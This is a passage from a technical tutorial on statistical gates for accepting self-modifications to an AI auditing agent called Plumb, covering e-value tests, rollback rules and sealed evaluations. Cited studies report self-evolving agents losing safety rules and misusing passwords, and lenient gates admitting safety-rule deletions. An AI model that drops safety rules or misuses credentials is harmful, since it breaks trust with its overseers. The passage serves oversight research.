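| Test a bundle of changes as a new generation | 1 | That generation's threshold | Yes |
| Restart the same test from zero | 1 | 296 | No |

**Resuming** means continuing the earlier test, which e-values allow. The developer keeps the e-value of 4.3, so the new pairs have to multiply it by about 68. If the true gain is 8 points, this takes about 330 more discordant pairs, which requires nearly 700 more targets. The first two generations left only 247 of their targets unused, so the developer decides to wait.

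The developer can resume a test only if the candidate, the incumbent, the grader and the stated claim have all stayed the same. If the developer reads the transcripts and improves the candidate, the old evidence applies only to the earlier version. Once generation 6 has replaced the incumbent, resuming candidate 3's test would show only that candidate 3 beats an outdated version.

Some gates do not allow a test to resume. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) uses the same shrinking schedule as Plumb's developer but a fixed number of runs per test. A candidate that its gate defers needs new data and a new share of the error budget.

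**Restarting** from zero discards unfavorable results as well as favorable ones. A useless candidate has up to a 0.34% chance of reaching the threshold of 296 in each attempt, so a developer who keeps restarting until one attempt succeeds could have a 50% chance of accepting it within about 205 attempts. With the usual threshold of 20, 14 attempts are enough for the same chance. A restart is valid only if it counts as a new generation, which after generation 6 would have a threshold of 1,612.

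In generation 6, the developer **bundles** changes 3, 4 and 5 into a new candidate. Change 4 now has a rule that Plumb must find evidence in two separate conversations before accusing a model. The candidate has a new level and new targets, so the results of the earlier tests cannot invalidate its test.

Most of the bundle's gain probably comes from the repaired tool, however, and neither of the other two changes has passed a test of its own. Stockfish normally forbids bundles for this reason. The number of possible bundles also grows quickly. Five failed changes can form 26 bundles of two or more, and each one tested uses up another level.

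### When the gate stops development

Changes 1, 3, 5 and 6 were all real improvements that met the false-alarm requirement. The gate accepted two of them and missed the other half. Ma and Wu propose reporting the share missed alongside the error rate, because a gate that never accepts anything has an error rate of zero.

Ma and Wu tested the idea on embodied agents (robots and other agents that act in a physical environment), using a very simple simulation. A robot learns to push ten objects that slide differently, starting with two and adding the others one at a time. A candidate has to improve on the new object without getting more than 5 points worse on the old ones. The simulation is small enough to measure every candidate exactly, so they could count the good updates that each gate rejected.

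The table gives averages over 32 series of eight updates. Each gate could use at most 2,000 simulated pushes per decision.

| Rule | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Gate using a Hoeffding bound | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Gate counting wins and losses | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% |
| No gate, trained on new and old examples | 100% | 0% | 100% |
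| No gate, trained on new examples only | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% |

The Hoeffding gate stopped all learning because its bound allows for the most variable results possible. With three requirements and the first level of the schedule, it needs

2 ln(6/0.0304) / 0.05² = 4,229 pairs

per requirement to show that performance on an old object has not dropped by 5 points, even if both versions give the same result every time. A bound based on the separate counts of wins and losses needs only 117 pairs in that case. When Ma and Wu gave every gate the same stream of candidates, the Hoeffding gate accepted none of 256 even with 20,000 pushes per decision, while the win-loss gate accepted 81 with 2,000 pushes and 229 with 20,000. A developer whose gate accepts nothing should therefore look for a more sensitive test before loosening the error level.

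Even the better gate finished far behind one of the ungated methods, which trained on old and new examples together. None of that method's 256 updates made the robot fail the requirement on old objects, and a gate helps little when nearly every proposal is good. The other ungated method, which trained only on new examples, ended up below its starting point. Hu and Tang found that after the first rewrite, most proposals from language models brought no improvement, so an auditing agent probably needs a gate. The simulation is too simple to show how strict that gate should be.

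Cai and colleagues found a similar bottleneck with language models. An agent for data-science programming proposed 288 changes to its own software, in three groups of 96. In repeated runs on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of each group appeared to meet the target. The target required a minimum gain on tasks the agent had failed and limited how much performance could change on other tasks. The gate used 48 validation tasks per decision and accepted two of the 288 changes. It rejected one change because the lower bound for the gain on failed tasks was 3.8 points and the rule required 5, but further runs confirmed that this change improved performance on those tasks by at least 5.6 points.

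To diagnose a stalled series, they take a random sample of proposals, including rejected ones, and measure them thoroughly on extra tasks. If few are good, the developer needs a better proposer. If many are good, the gate needs more data or a more sensitive test. The diagnosis itself takes a lot of data. The 39% figure, for example, had a 90% interval from 14% to 65%.

A more lenient error level lets in harmful changes along with useful ones. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measured this with an agent that had four overlapping written rules against using other people's passwords. On batches of 40 tasks, a paired test at the 5% level accepted a real gain of 7.5 points in only 8% of decisions. At the 20% level, it accepted that gain in 54% of decisions, but it also accepted 17% of proposals to delete a safety rule whose loss did not show because another rule still worked.

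Extra conditions can block good changes too. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a study of how agents evolve, the number of candidate pools that kept their best candidate fell from fifteen to six when the gate also limited losses relative to the incumbent.

### Provisional use and rollback

If the test hasn't settled whether a candidate is better, the developer can also deploy it provisionally and return to the incumbent if problems appear. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, treats every admission as provisional. An update moves from candidate to active, and later evidence can lead the developer to revise, quarantine or retire it. The survey recommends stricter admission requirements for updates that could do more damage.

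For Plumb, this would mean using candidate 3 on real models alongside the incumbent. A person investigates if either version reports a problem, so anything the incumbent finds is investigated even if the candidate misses it. This requires twice as many audits and produces more false alarms.

The developer must also keep testing later candidates against the incumbent. Otherwise the provisional version would become the standard without passing a test, and unproven changes could pile up as they do with no gate.

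The developer needs a rule for when to return to the incumbent. One option is to run both versions regularly on the same unused planted targets and bet on the incumbent. With a stake of 0.4, nine straight losses by the candidate bring the total to 20.7, which could trigger the rollback. If the candidate is at least as good as the incumbent, the chance of ever triggering a rollback is at most 5%.

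Rollback restores the software but does not reverse what happened while the new version was in use. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that it cannot undo a crushed object or a damaged gripper. It also cannot undo the consequences of Plumb clearing a dangerous model. Provisional use is therefore reasonable while the incumbent's reports still count, but much riskier when the candidate works alone.

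The damage may also stay hidden until something else changes. One of So and colleagues' agents lost several safety rules during development but still misused passwords in only 2.5% of runs. A weaker language model given the same instructions misused them in 57.5%. A developer who moves Plumb to a different underlying model should repeat the false-alarm test, even if months of provisional use have brought no complaints.

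### Confirmation on the sealed targets

After generation 6, the developer opens the sealed pool to measure the total improvement since the original version. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) describes a similar step in a system that improves robot policies. That system can read a locked evaluation only when development ends.

Half of Plumb's 200 sealed targets learned their behaviour through a training method used nowhere else in the project. The original and final versions each audit every target once. The developer looks at the results only after all 200 pairs of audits are complete, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid.

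| Sealed targets | Original version succeeds | Final version succeeds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with familiar training | 36 | 75 | 39 points |
| 100 with new training | 34 | 59 | 25 points |
| All 200 | 70 | 134 | 32 points |

The final version wins 88 pairs and loses 24. The standard error of the gain is

√((88 + 24)/200 − 0.32²) / √200 = 4.8 points,

so the interval runs from about 23 to 41 points.

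Adding up the gains observed in the two accepted generations would have given a higher figure of 50 points, since candidate 1 was ahead by 28 when its test stopped and candidate 6 by 22. Their true gains add up to 42, and most of the difference comes from generation 1, whose test stopped during a lucky streak. The sealed result is lower still, mainly because Plumb improved less on targets with the unfamiliar kind of training, so the developer should report the two halves separately.

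The developer also runs the final version on 100 new clean models, because the earlier false-alarm tests covered only the list of 60. It wrongly accuses five of them, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true false-alarm rate on such models is below about 10%.
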